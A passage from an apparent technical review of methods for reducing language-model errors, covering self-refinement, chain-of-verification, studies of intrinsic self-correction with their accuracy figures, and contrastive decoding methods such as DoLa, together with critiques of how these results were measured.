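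The method worked well on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. Judges who compared GPT-4's first and revised replies in a conversation preferred the revised ones 74.6% of the time. The method barely helped on school-level mathematics, where ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems at first and 75.0% after revision.

The reason was poor checking. ChatGPT found no fault with its answers to 94% of the problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than 5%.

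### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced general criticism with specific factual questions. The same model carries out all four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

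In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg as politicians born in New York City. When asked where each was born, it answered Chicago, Queens and Boston, so only Trump stayed on the list.

A model that can see its draft tends to repeat the draft's errors, so in the "factored" version of chain-of-verification, the model answers each question meant to check the draft in a separate prompt that leaves the draft out. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on short biographies written by Llama 65B, a Meta base model, and scored them with an automatic fact-checker. The share of supported facts was 55.9% without checking, 60.8% when the model could see its draft and 63.7% when it could not. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the share to 71.4%.

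They also asked Llama 65B 56 questions such as which politicians were born in Boston. Checking raised the share of names that were right from 17% to 36%. Deleting names at random would have left the share at 17%, so the model must have used some knowledge of who was born where. But the lists also became much shorter. On average, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 and right names from 0.59 to 0.38. The gain therefore came partly from using knowledge the model already had and partly from added caution. The same is true of the biographies, where multiplying the averages suggests that wrong facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 and right ones from about 9.3 to 8.8.

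Caution does not explain every result. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of all correct answers that it gave rose from 38% to 46%.

The birthplace questions show why checking an answer can be easier than generating one. Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. To write a list, the model has to go from a city to the people born there. Check questions go from a person to a birthplace, which is the order biographies normally use. Models often recall a fact in only one direction, so a check question can help the model recall facts it missed when writing the list.

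The form of the check matters too. On a harder set of lists, 22% of entries were right when the model checked its answers with open questions, and 19% were right when it used yes-or-no questions. That difference is small for a sample of 55 lists, but in some examples ChatGPT agreed with whatever a yes-or-no question stated, true or false.

### Outside labels and unfair baselines

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the right answer to begin with. They found that several reported gains came from the design of the experiments.

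Some earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model kept every right answer and tried again only after a wrong one, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Random guessing after each wrong answer would do nearly as well on CommonSenseQA. A model that picked an untried option at random, up to twice per question, would correct half of its errors and reach about 88%.

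Two rounds of revision without the answer key lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 GSM8K problems. Llama-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA also fell sharply, from 64.0% to between 36.5% and 43.0%, depending on which of three feedback prompts it received. With the same prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3 points on the two tests. The request to review their answers may have biased the weaker models toward choosing another option.

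Self-refinement also uses several responses per question, so a fair baseline should use the same number. Huang and colleagues tested a related method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. This debate used nine responses in total and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single response. A majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%.

A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts. Their feedback prompt explained the task more fully than their first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first answer, and revising that answer lowered coverage to 75.1%.

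*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, found no study in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, or on tasks unusually well suited to it.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

Revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly at first. Let $C$ be the share of all questions on which revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and $S$ the share on which it does the reverse. The answers that were right at first either stay right or become wrong, so a share $a-S$ stays right. Adding the corrected ones gives the new accuracy:

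$$a' = a + C - S$$

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how often revision corrected or spoiled the answers of five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11.0% of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly. Revision turned wrong answers into correct ones on 11.0% of all the questions and correct answers into wrong ones on 8.5%, raising accuracy to 13.5%.

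Haiku's revisions were closer to a fresh set of answers than to a modest improvement on the first set. Haiku began with 22 right answers and changed 17 of them to wrong ones, while correcting 22 of its 178 wrong answers. If each of those 39 changes had been equally likely to help or harm, a net gain of five or more would not have been unusual.

The formula also shows why accurate models have less to gain. Suppose revision corrects a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones. Then

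$$a' = a + (1-a)f - as$$

and revision helps only if

$$a < \frac{f}{f+s}$$

If a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, revision raises its accuracy when it starts below 80% and lowers it when it starts above. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so to break even it would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

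### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where revision works, and the clearest case was logical satisfiability. A model receives a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false" and must give every variable a value so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions one by one. The table gives accuracy before and after one revision, along with the shares of all questions where the revision changed a wrong answer to a right one and a right answer to a wrong one.

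| Model | Satisfiability | Corrected / spoiled | Humanity's Last Exam | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
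| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

(The last row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro for satisfiability and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.)

On satisfiability problems, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, because they could confirm that the original was right. On the exam questions, they changed about two right answers to wrong ones for every three wrong answers they corrected, and only DeepSeek and Flash Lite made statistically reliable gains.

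Even those gains are weak evidence that the model knows the answers. The exam consists of questions that leading models had failed, so switching away from a first answer can raise accuracy regardless of what the model knows. If every question had five options, replacing each of Haiku's first answers with a different option at random would raise its accuracy from 11% to about 22%.

Stav and colleagues then looked at 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each kind for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. The average gain from revision tended to be larger for tasks rated higher on either measure, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised scores by 10.1 points on counting objects and 7.9 on sorting words, but lowered them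 by 2.5 points on questions about sport and 4.3 on recommending films. The correlations were weaker for individual models, and the largest gain (16.2 points) came on logic puzzles that the judges rated only moderately easy to verify.

Some of Huang and colleagues' objections still apply to this experiment. For satisfiability, the revision prompt included an instruction to go through the conditions one by one, and the first prompt did not. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have produced part of the gain. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with voting or any other method that uses a similar amount of computation. Still, revision spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers and corrected up to 32.5%, which is hard to explain unless the models could detect which of their solutions were wrong.

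### A more favourable benchmark

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reported larger gains than most earlier work. They tested several models on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results across models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%, and Chain-of-Verification raised it to 37.4%. On GSM8K, both methods raised accuracy by more than 5 points. On CommonSenseQA, Self-Refine raised it by 1.1 points and Chain-of-Verification lowered it by 1.4.

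The GPQA result depends on a suspiciously low baseline. Tie and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B at 7.5%, when guessing among the four options would score 25%. Bahuguna measured 34.2% for single samples from the same model on GPQA Diamond, a subset of those questions. Tie and colleagues' first prompt, or the way they extracted answers from the responses, probably lost many right answers that a longer procedure then recovered. The gains of 4 to 7 points on competition mathematics, where the baseline was 75.1%, are more believable.

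On three of the harder datasets, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At these rates, revision would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 84%. This is the strongest result in favour of revision without outside feedback, although a poor first prompt would inflate the 40.8% too.

Models with built-in reasoning gained little on average. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues group with the reasoning models, scored close to its baseline on most datasets. Reasoning models may already check their work before they answer.

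### Why recognition can succeed where recall fails

A model can check a mathematical answer by looking for a faulty step in its written working, but a one-line answer to a trivia question has no working to check. Successful revision of such an answer needs another explanation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) takes one from neuroscience, where researchers distinguish two accounts of confidence.

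In a first-order system, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. For a language model, this signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. A low probability can indicate doubt, but the chosen answer still scores highest, so the signal gives no reason to prefer a different one. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer once it is complete and can favour a different one.

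Kumaran and colleagues compare generating an answer and then checking it to recall and recognition. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may say Sydney, then realise it is wrong on hearing it. Similarly, a language model has only the question to work from when it generates the first token of an answer. Afterwards it can process the question and the whole answer together, and assess how well they fit.

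In one test, Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions, using greedy decoding and no reasoning, and rated its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, it was shown each question with its answer and judged whether the answer was right. Finally, it was shown its verdict and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The reported significance test implies that the second attempt corrected roughly 310 wrong answers (4.3% of the questions) and spoiled roughly 40 right ones (0.6%).

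The self-check was heavily biased towards approval. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. It nearly always changed the wrong answers it had rejected, and it also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. In both cases, roughly a third of the new answers were right.

Decoding was greedy, so the 3.7-point gain did not come from random sampling. But part of it may come from reasoning rather than checking. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were often long and included some, and writing more text before answering helps models recall facts. The longer answers were also harder to grade. GPT-4o's grades agreed with simple text matching for 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the second ones.

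### An internal signal of which errors are fixable

The stronger evidence for a second-order process comes from Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations at the line break after the answer in the checking prompt, where the network has processed the question and the answer but not yet the request to check it. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance, scoring 0.48. Its stated confidence scored 0.74 and the probe scored 0.96. Gemma's verdict therefore depends on something other than the signal that produced the answer.

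The first-order signal is still useful. Token probabilities scored 0.76 at predicting whether the first answer was right, and stated confidence scored 0.74. The separate signal matters mainly because it can disagree with the answer already given.

To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers replaced the answer in the checking prompt with an uninformative average, which left Gemma almost unable to tell its right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone recovered about 74% of this ability. Averaging out the line break but leaving the answer intact had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. The activation at the line break can therefore drive the self-check, but the model does not need it. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that this kind of evidence is needed, in addition to probe accuracy,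 to conclude that a model uses what the probe reads.

The same position also carries some information about which errors Gemma can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, no combination of its confidence, token probabilities and verdict strength predicted which new answers would be right. A probe scored a modest 0.61. A control classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer scored 0.59 at predicting whether second answers were right. If the control covered the same answers, the probe added little.

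Other tests gave clearer results. The probe scored 0.77 for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B on its own trivia answers. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 when Gemma had to replace wrong answers supplied by the researchers, and 0.86 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A model seems to hold some information about whether it can produce a better answer, separate from its information about whether the current answer is wrong. Using a probe to decide when to revise would again depend partly on labels from outside the model.

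### The self-correction blind spot

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers when the prompt attributed them to "the candidate" instead of to Gemma. But GPT-4o had written the answers attributed to the candidate, and a model finds its own errors the most plausible. An experiment that tests whether the attribution itself matters has to use the same errors under both attributions.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. They selected problems on which the model then failed to correct the claim, and asked it to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, tool output or an entry in the system's memory. A judge model assessed whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

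In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model explicitly corrected errors more often when at least one of the labels attributed them to a source outside its own reasoning. These increases were statistically significant and ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 87% of them when they appeared as memory entries. Each combination used only 30 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but many of the differences are too large to be explained by chance.

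Some of the effect comes from drawing attention to the claim. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 16.7% of the errors when prompted only to audit, 40.0% when a copy of the claim appeared between plain markers, and 70.0% when the copy appeared as a memory entry. Pointing to the claim accounts for nearly half of the gain, and presenting it as a memory entry accounts for the rest. In a separate control, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. Telling the model that its earlier reasoning might contain errors did not help.

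The outside label made errors easier for a reader to find but barely changed the final answers. Models often worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim, so the label mostly made them report an error they could already work around. The errors were also planted, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to recognise, whatever their label.

Tsui had named this asymmetry the self-correction blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" could prompt models to correct themselves, and attributed the blind spot to a shortage of self-correction examples in instruction-tuning data. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that instruction tuning rewards models for responding to other people's messages but seldom for disputing their own reasoning. Training on reasoning may remove much of the problem, since DeepSeek-R1 flagged every planted error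 under every label in a small test.

### Repeated checks

Repeated self-checks might catch errors that a single check misses. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of reasoning questions. The model writes its reasoning in separate steps and then checks the answer. If it rejects the answer, it identifies the first faulty step and resumes from the step before it. This repeats until the model accepts an answer, fails to find a faulty step or reaches a limit.

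This procedure raised accuracy by 20 to 40% over ordinary reasoning when answers were checked against an answer key. When the models checked their own answers, it corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and made 10.9% of the initially correct ones wrong. At these rates, revision lowers the accuracy of any model that initially gets more than 36% of answers right.

Combining nine self-checks at each round made the check stricter or more lenient, depending on the rule, but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Revising only when all nine rejected the answer reduced the spoiled share to 6.0%, but also reduced the corrected share to 3.5%, so the break-even accuracy was still about 37%. Revising when any one of the nine rejected the answer spoiled 21.4% and corrected 8.1%.

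Self-checks also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds. Some of this decline is a selection effect, because a question reaches a later round only if the model has rejected its earlier answers, which leaves the questions where it tends to reject its answers. But false rejections still do harm, because each one gives the model another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. When the process ended because the model had rejected its answer but could not find a faulty step, 51% of the initially right answers had become wrong, compared with 77% when it ended at the limit on rounds.

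Samanta and colleagues therefore returned to the first answer in both of these cases, and kept a revision only if the model had accepted it. With this rule, the procedure corrected more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round, and it beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on every model except the smallest. They chose the rule after measuring which endings did the most harm, apparently on the same benchmarks, so it may help less on new questions.

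## Contrasting a strong prediction with a weaker one

Self-refinement changes an answer after the model has written it. Contrastive decoding acts earlier, each time the program picks a token. It compares the model's prediction with a weaker one and favours tokens to which the stronger prediction gives a much higher probability. The two predictions share many faults, such as a tendency to repeat text, but only the stronger one reflects the harder material learned in training. Subtracting the weaker prediction from the stronger one should therefore bring out that material.

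### The score and the cutoff

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model with a small one from the same family, such as Meta's OPT with 13 billion parameters and a version about a hundredth of its size. They score each candidate token $x$ by

$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{strong}}(x)-\log p_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

In one of the paper's examples, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and greedy decoding from the large model would repeat them. The large model gives the right continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast strongly favours it because the small model gives it a much lower probability.

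Used alone, this score has two faults. It can give nonsense a high score. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8\times10^{-14}$ under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is nearly 40,000, so "NetMessage" scored higher than "1961". The score can also be too low for an easy, correct choice. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero and many bad continuations score higher.

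Li and colleagues fix both problems with a plausibility cutoff. A token stays in the running only if

$$p_{\text{strong}}(x)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\max_w p_{\text{strong}}(w)$$

with $\alpha=0.1$. This removes "NetMessage". It also protects "orn", because no other token can reach a tenth of 0.99.

The cutoff also prevents the method from correcting false answers that the strong predictor gives with high confidence. If the predictor gives one token a probability above $1/(1+\alpha)$, or about 0.91, all the others fall below the cutoff and the contrast cannot change the choice.

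Li and colleagues designed the method for long passages of prose and measured fluency and coherence, not truth. Other researchers later applied it to factual errors.

### DoLa: an early layer as the weak predictor

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the weak prediction from an earlier layer of the same network, so it needs no second model. A language model's output head normally turns the final layer's vector into a probability for every token. DoLa applies the same head to the vector from an earlier layer $j$, which gives the prediction $q_j$ that the model would make if it stopped there. This is possible because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector changes gradually.

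At every token, DoLa compares the final prediction $q_N$ with those of the candidate layers and picks the layer that differs most. It measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)},\qquad R=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is zero when two predictions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they have no possible tokens in common. If $m$ is the chosen layer, DoLa scores each token that passes the cutoff by $\log q_N(x)-\log q_m(x)$.

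Chuang and colleagues based this on how predictions develop in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that was one of Meta's first LLaMA models. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers, while those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing near the end. Chuang and colleagues inferred that the last layers were adding facts.

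On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the scores of four LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The table shows the percentages before and after DoLa. Its last column leaves out replies of "I have no comment", on the assumption that the judge counted them all as true.

| Model | True | "I have no comment" | True among other replies |
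|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 28 → 42 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 34 → 48 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 39 → 53 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 38 → 52 |

Added caution cannot explain these gains, because the models declined less often with DoLa. The 33-billion-parameter model gave fewer true answers overall only because it declined fewer questions. Among the questions each model answered, the share of true answers rose by about 13 percentage points at every model size.

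Ordinary contrastive decoding had the opposite effect. With LLaMA-7B as the weak predictor, the 33-billion-parameter model's share of true answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but its share of "I have no comment" replies also rose, from 38.1% to 62.7%. Chuang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt suggests that reply and the larger model follows instructions better. The contrast amplifies any difference between the two predictors, including differences unrelated to facts.

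In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the share of probability on true answers rose from 40.6% to 63.8% for LLaMA-7B. Half of that gain came from how the answers were scored. Chuang and colleagues had left out the final step that turns the contrast scores into probabilities, and including it lowered the result to 52.2%. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) explain that without this step, every token's score was positive, so longer answers received higher totals. They could raise the benchmark result without any contrast by adding a constant to every token's score.

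### When the contrast helps and when it harms

The following numbers are invented. Suppose one person asks a model for the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is the best-known city, and another asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. For each question, assume that no other token passes the cutoff.

| Candidate | Final layer | Early layer | Final ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
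| Seattle (false) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Olympia (true) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Arthritis (false) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Nothing (true) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

Greedy decoding answers Seattle. DoLa answers Olympia, because the early layer already favoured Seattle while Olympia gained most of its probability later. On the second question, greedy decoding gives the misconception, "arthritis", and DoLa raises that word's probability from 63% to 87% when the scores are converted back into probabilities. An early layer might well give "nothing" a high probability because it is a common word, whereas the model had to learn the link between knuckles and arthritis.

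The same rule can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the first question had asked for the state's largest city and the probabilities were the same, DoLa would still have chosen Olympia. For any two candidates $a$ and $b$ that pass the cutoff,

$$s(a)-s(b)=\log\frac{q_N(a)}{q_N(b)}-\log\frac{q_m(a)}{q_m(b)}$$

The first term measures how much more likely $a$ is than $b$ at the final layer, and the second measures the same at the early layer. DoLa therefore chooses the candidate whose odds improved between the layers, even if the other is still more likely at the final layer. If both are equally likely at the early layer, the second term is zero and DoLa makes the same choice as greedy decoding.

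Chuang and colleagues give examples of both success and failure. LLaMA-33B said that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. It also stopped claiming that you must wait 24 hours to report a missing person. So a true answer can gain more in the late layers than a popular misconception does. But when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model answered "I have no comment" without DoLa, and with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide.

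### Do facts emerge in the late layers?

DoLa assumes that right answers gain probability in the model's later layers, and that tempting wrong answers are already probable in the earlier ones. The evidence for the first assumption is stronger.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) traced predictions through the layers of four open models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final layer. Later layers replaced nearly 80% of these early predictions. When the model recalled a one-token fact correctly, the answer first appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. Words such as "the" appeared at about layer 5, and the first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25.

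Facts therefore appear later than function words, though often in the middle of the network rather than near the end. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work that places stored facts in the middle layers. Their own results give less support to the second assumption, because the earliest guesses are mostly common words, not plausible wrong answers such as Seattle. Their main analysis of recalled facts covers only correct answers, so it does not show when false ones appear. A model also learns popular misconceptions from its training text and may recall them at the same depth as facts.

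Da Silva and colleagues compared the two directly, using TruthfulQA. In most models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. An early layer that gives both answers similar probabilities cannot help DoLa choose between them.

Another weakness of DoLa is how it reads the early layers. It applies the output head directly to their intermediate vectors, which can give unreliable results. To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues read each layer through a small translator that other researchers had trained for it. Part of what DoLa subtracts may therefore come from the mismatch between the output head and the early layers' vectors, instead of from what those layers predict.

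Two checks by Chuang and colleagues give conflicting evidence about whether DoLa's choice of layer matters. Replacing the chosen layer with the vector that enters the first layer gave LLaMA-7B 61.7% on the multiple-choice measure, almost as good as DoLa's 63.8%. That vector represents only the latest token, so its prediction cannot contain a tempting answer to the question. However, the bias towards long answers probably inflated both scores, which could hide a real difference. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a passage, picking the layer at random lowered accuracy for the three larger LLaMA models, while DoLa raised it. So the choice of layer does matter, though perhaps not for the reason Chuang and colleagues proposed.

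### Replications on other models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using corrected scoring. They tried several settings for each model and reported the best. The table gives percentages without and with DoLa for six of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA, top choice true | TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | FACTOR (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
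| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1, the family in the original study, gained on all three measures. Scores for Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B did not change, and the two remaining models lost a little on some measures. Picking the best setting for each model should have favoured DoLa, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing.

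Even the gain in Llama 1's top choices appeared only when Da Silva and colleagues turned the cutoff off. At the usual $\alpha=0.1$, the score was 25%, slightly below the ordinary model's. A program can score ready-made answers without a cutoff, but if it wrote text that way, tokens like "NetMessage" would return.

These tests did not include written answers, where DoLa's original evidence was strongest. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested written answers from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. All seven DoLa settings scored below greedy decoding. Stronger contrast between two models raised truthfulness from 84% to 93% but cut informativeness from 76% to 42%.

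Other ways of choosing the early layer work about as well as DoLa's. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) chose it using the model's attention patterns instead of the divergence between predictions, and matched or beat DoLa on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. DoLa tended to concentrate probability on a single answer, which helps when only the top choice is scored, while the attention-based versions spread it over several right answers, which helps when all of them are scored. Some of the difference between such methods may therefore come from how well their spread of probability suits the measure, rather than from a difference in knowledge.

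### Other weak predictors

Several researchers have replaced the early layer with a predictor designed to be wrong. Induce-then-contrast decoding, as *DHI* (2026) describes it, makes a copy of the model hallucinate and then subtracts that copy's predictions. One way to make the copy hallucinate is to train it on false statements. The answering model's weights stay fixed, but the method needs outside labels because someone has to know which statements are false. The other way is to prompt the copy to make things up, which adds an instruction but no facts. *DHI* trains its weak copy on factual text with an altered objective. It needs no false examples, but someone must still supply text known to be factual.

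Another group of methods uses many layers at once. *SLED* (2024) contrasts the final layer with earlier ones to estimate which tokens the model's latent knowledge supports, then shifts the final scores slightly towards those tokens. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's scores across the layers and uses the trend to adjust the final prediction, with reported gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) also tracks each token across the layers, on the grounds that no single layer suits every token.

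Using more layers gives a less noisy estimate of how a token's score grows, but that helps only if growth indicates truth. If a misconception's score grows steadily through the network, a fitted line will favour it too. These methods do not use labelled facts directly, but tuning them can require labelled questions. To reproduce SLED, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) tuned two settings on GSM8K separately for each model.

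Context-aware decoding deliberately adds outside information. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) ran the same model with and without a supplied document and amplified the difference between its predictions. For LLaMA, this improved measures of factual accuracy in summaries by 14.3%. The method works especially well when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. It can therefore supply facts that were never in the weights, but it will also favour the document when the document is wrong. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a related method, DeCoRe, which adds no new document and instead uses the same model with some of its attention components switched off as the weak predictor.

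### Random noise in place of the contrast

The most detailed tests of whether a contrast detects errors use models that describe images. These models often mention objects that are not there. The weak predictor is usually the same model given a degraded input, such as a noisy version of the image, which should make it rely more on what pictures typically contain.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. A useful contrast should push false "yes" answers towards "no" and leave true ones alone. When the weak input was a noisy image, the size of the push barely distinguished false answers from true ones, with a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The contrast moved 96.5% of the false answers further towards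 "yes". Adding one fixed number to the score for "yes" on every question gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods tested.

The model had the information it needed, since a probe on its activations could detect whether the object was present. But the weak predictor's activations contained much of the same information, so the subtraction largely cancelled it.

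When LLaVA wrote captions by ordinary sampling, 57.4% of them mentioned an object that was not in the image. The noisy-image contrast left this rate almost unchanged at 57.2%. The plausibility cutoff alone lowered it to 53.4%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 50.0%. When Bendre and colleagues kept the cutoff but replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the rate was 51.4%. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) had already argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the cutoff produces apparent gains by making sampling behave like greedy decoding.

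This criticism applies only partly to DoLa. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding as the baseline for written TruthfulQA answers, so the cutoff cannot account for those gains. Their baseline for chatbot replies was sampling, however, so the cutoff may have helped there. Errors about an image also differ from errors about stored facts. And contrastive methods may not all behave alike. *CONCOR* (2026) measures how each one changes the scores of right and hallucinated candidates, and found substantial differences.

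### Surfacing or reweighting?

Because of the cutoff, the contrast can't correct most errors that a model makes confidently. In the Volvo B58 example from *Inside-Out*, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Those figures are for whole answers, but the first tokens probably have similar probabilities. If so, the cutoff would be about 0.08 and would exclude "Volvo" before the contrast could favour it, even though a probe on the same activations ranked "Volvo" above "BMW".

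For the same reason, contrastive decoding should do little for pass@k when $k$ is large. It can raise the probability of an answer that the model already gives fairly often, but it removes most of the rare ones. Reasoning can make those rare answers more likely because it changes the text the model is working from, while contrastive decoding only rescores candidates for the next token.

DoLa does better on the tests for caution and imported labels. With DoLa, the Llama 1 models answered more questions, and a larger share of their answers were true. Chuang and colleagues used labelled questions only to choose one of two to four ranges of layers, which adds at most two bits of information. But the best range varied by task, with late layers working best for the short answers of TruthfulQA and early layers for the long passages of FACTOR.

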